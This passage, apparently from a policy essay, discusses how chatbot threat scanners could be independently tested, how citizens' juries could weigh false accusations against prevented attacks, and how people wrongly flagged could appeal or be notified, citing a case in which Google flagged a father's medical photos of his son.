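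A tester could give chatbot scanners realistic threats, harmless fiction and slang from different groups, then count the mistakes on each. The results would be most convincing if the company could not choose the examples or stop publication. But outside evaluators usually depend on the company for access, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may make its staff more cautious about talking to evaluators.

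Government testers are independent of the company, but if the US government tests a model and keeps the criteria and results secret, the public must trust the government instead of the company. A partial solution is to let a second body, such as a court, a parliamentary committee or a national auditor, see the secret material and report publicly on whether the testers followed their own rules.

### Citizen deliberation

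Testing can show that a scanner reports 750 harmless people for each attack prevented, but someone still has to decide whether to accept that. In a citizens' jury, a small group chosen to reflect the population hears from experts over several days, questions them and makes recommendations. Unlike a poll, this gives people time to learn the facts before they state their values.

In 2019, two British juries of 18 people each considered a related trade-off between an AI system's accuracy and its ability to explain its decisions. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues later reported that the jurors generally preferred accuracy for medical uses, such as diagnosing a stroke, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy for recruitment and criminal justice. So ordinary people could handle a technical trade-off and give different answers for different uses, which a single poll question about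 "AI" might have hidden.

Thirty-six people cannot represent a whole country, and whoever picks the witnesses can influence the verdict. Jurors would probably choose a lower threshold for a scanner if they heard only from bereaved families than if they heard only from people whom the police wrongly questioned. Jurors may also fail to agree when a topic has become tied to political identity. A jury is therefore better suited to advising a legislature than to replacing it, and the legislature should have to explain publicly why it rejects any of the advice.

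### Appeals for people wrongly flagged

A fair threshold will still produce false accusations, and the people accused need a way to clear themselves. In 2022 Kashmir Hill of the *New York Times* reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's swollen genitals because a nurse asked for pictures before a medical appointment. Google's software flagged the photos as child abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google refused to restore the account even after he sent it the police report.

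Google did offer an appeal, so the case shows that an appeal process is not enough. The person deciding the appeal must be willing to consider new evidence, especially from the police, and should not be the reviewer who made the original decision. An outside body would be better still for serious cases, because a company that admits it wrongly accused someone may face a lawsuit.

People also cannot appeal against a referral they do not know about. Telling a user immediately could warn someone who is planning an attack, which justifies delaying the notice but not withholding it permanently. Under American law, investigators must notify the people named in a wiretap order within 90 days of its end, unless a judge agrees to postpone the notice. A similar rule for chatbot referrals could require the company to tell the user once the police have closed the case, and let the user ask the company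 and the police to correct their records.
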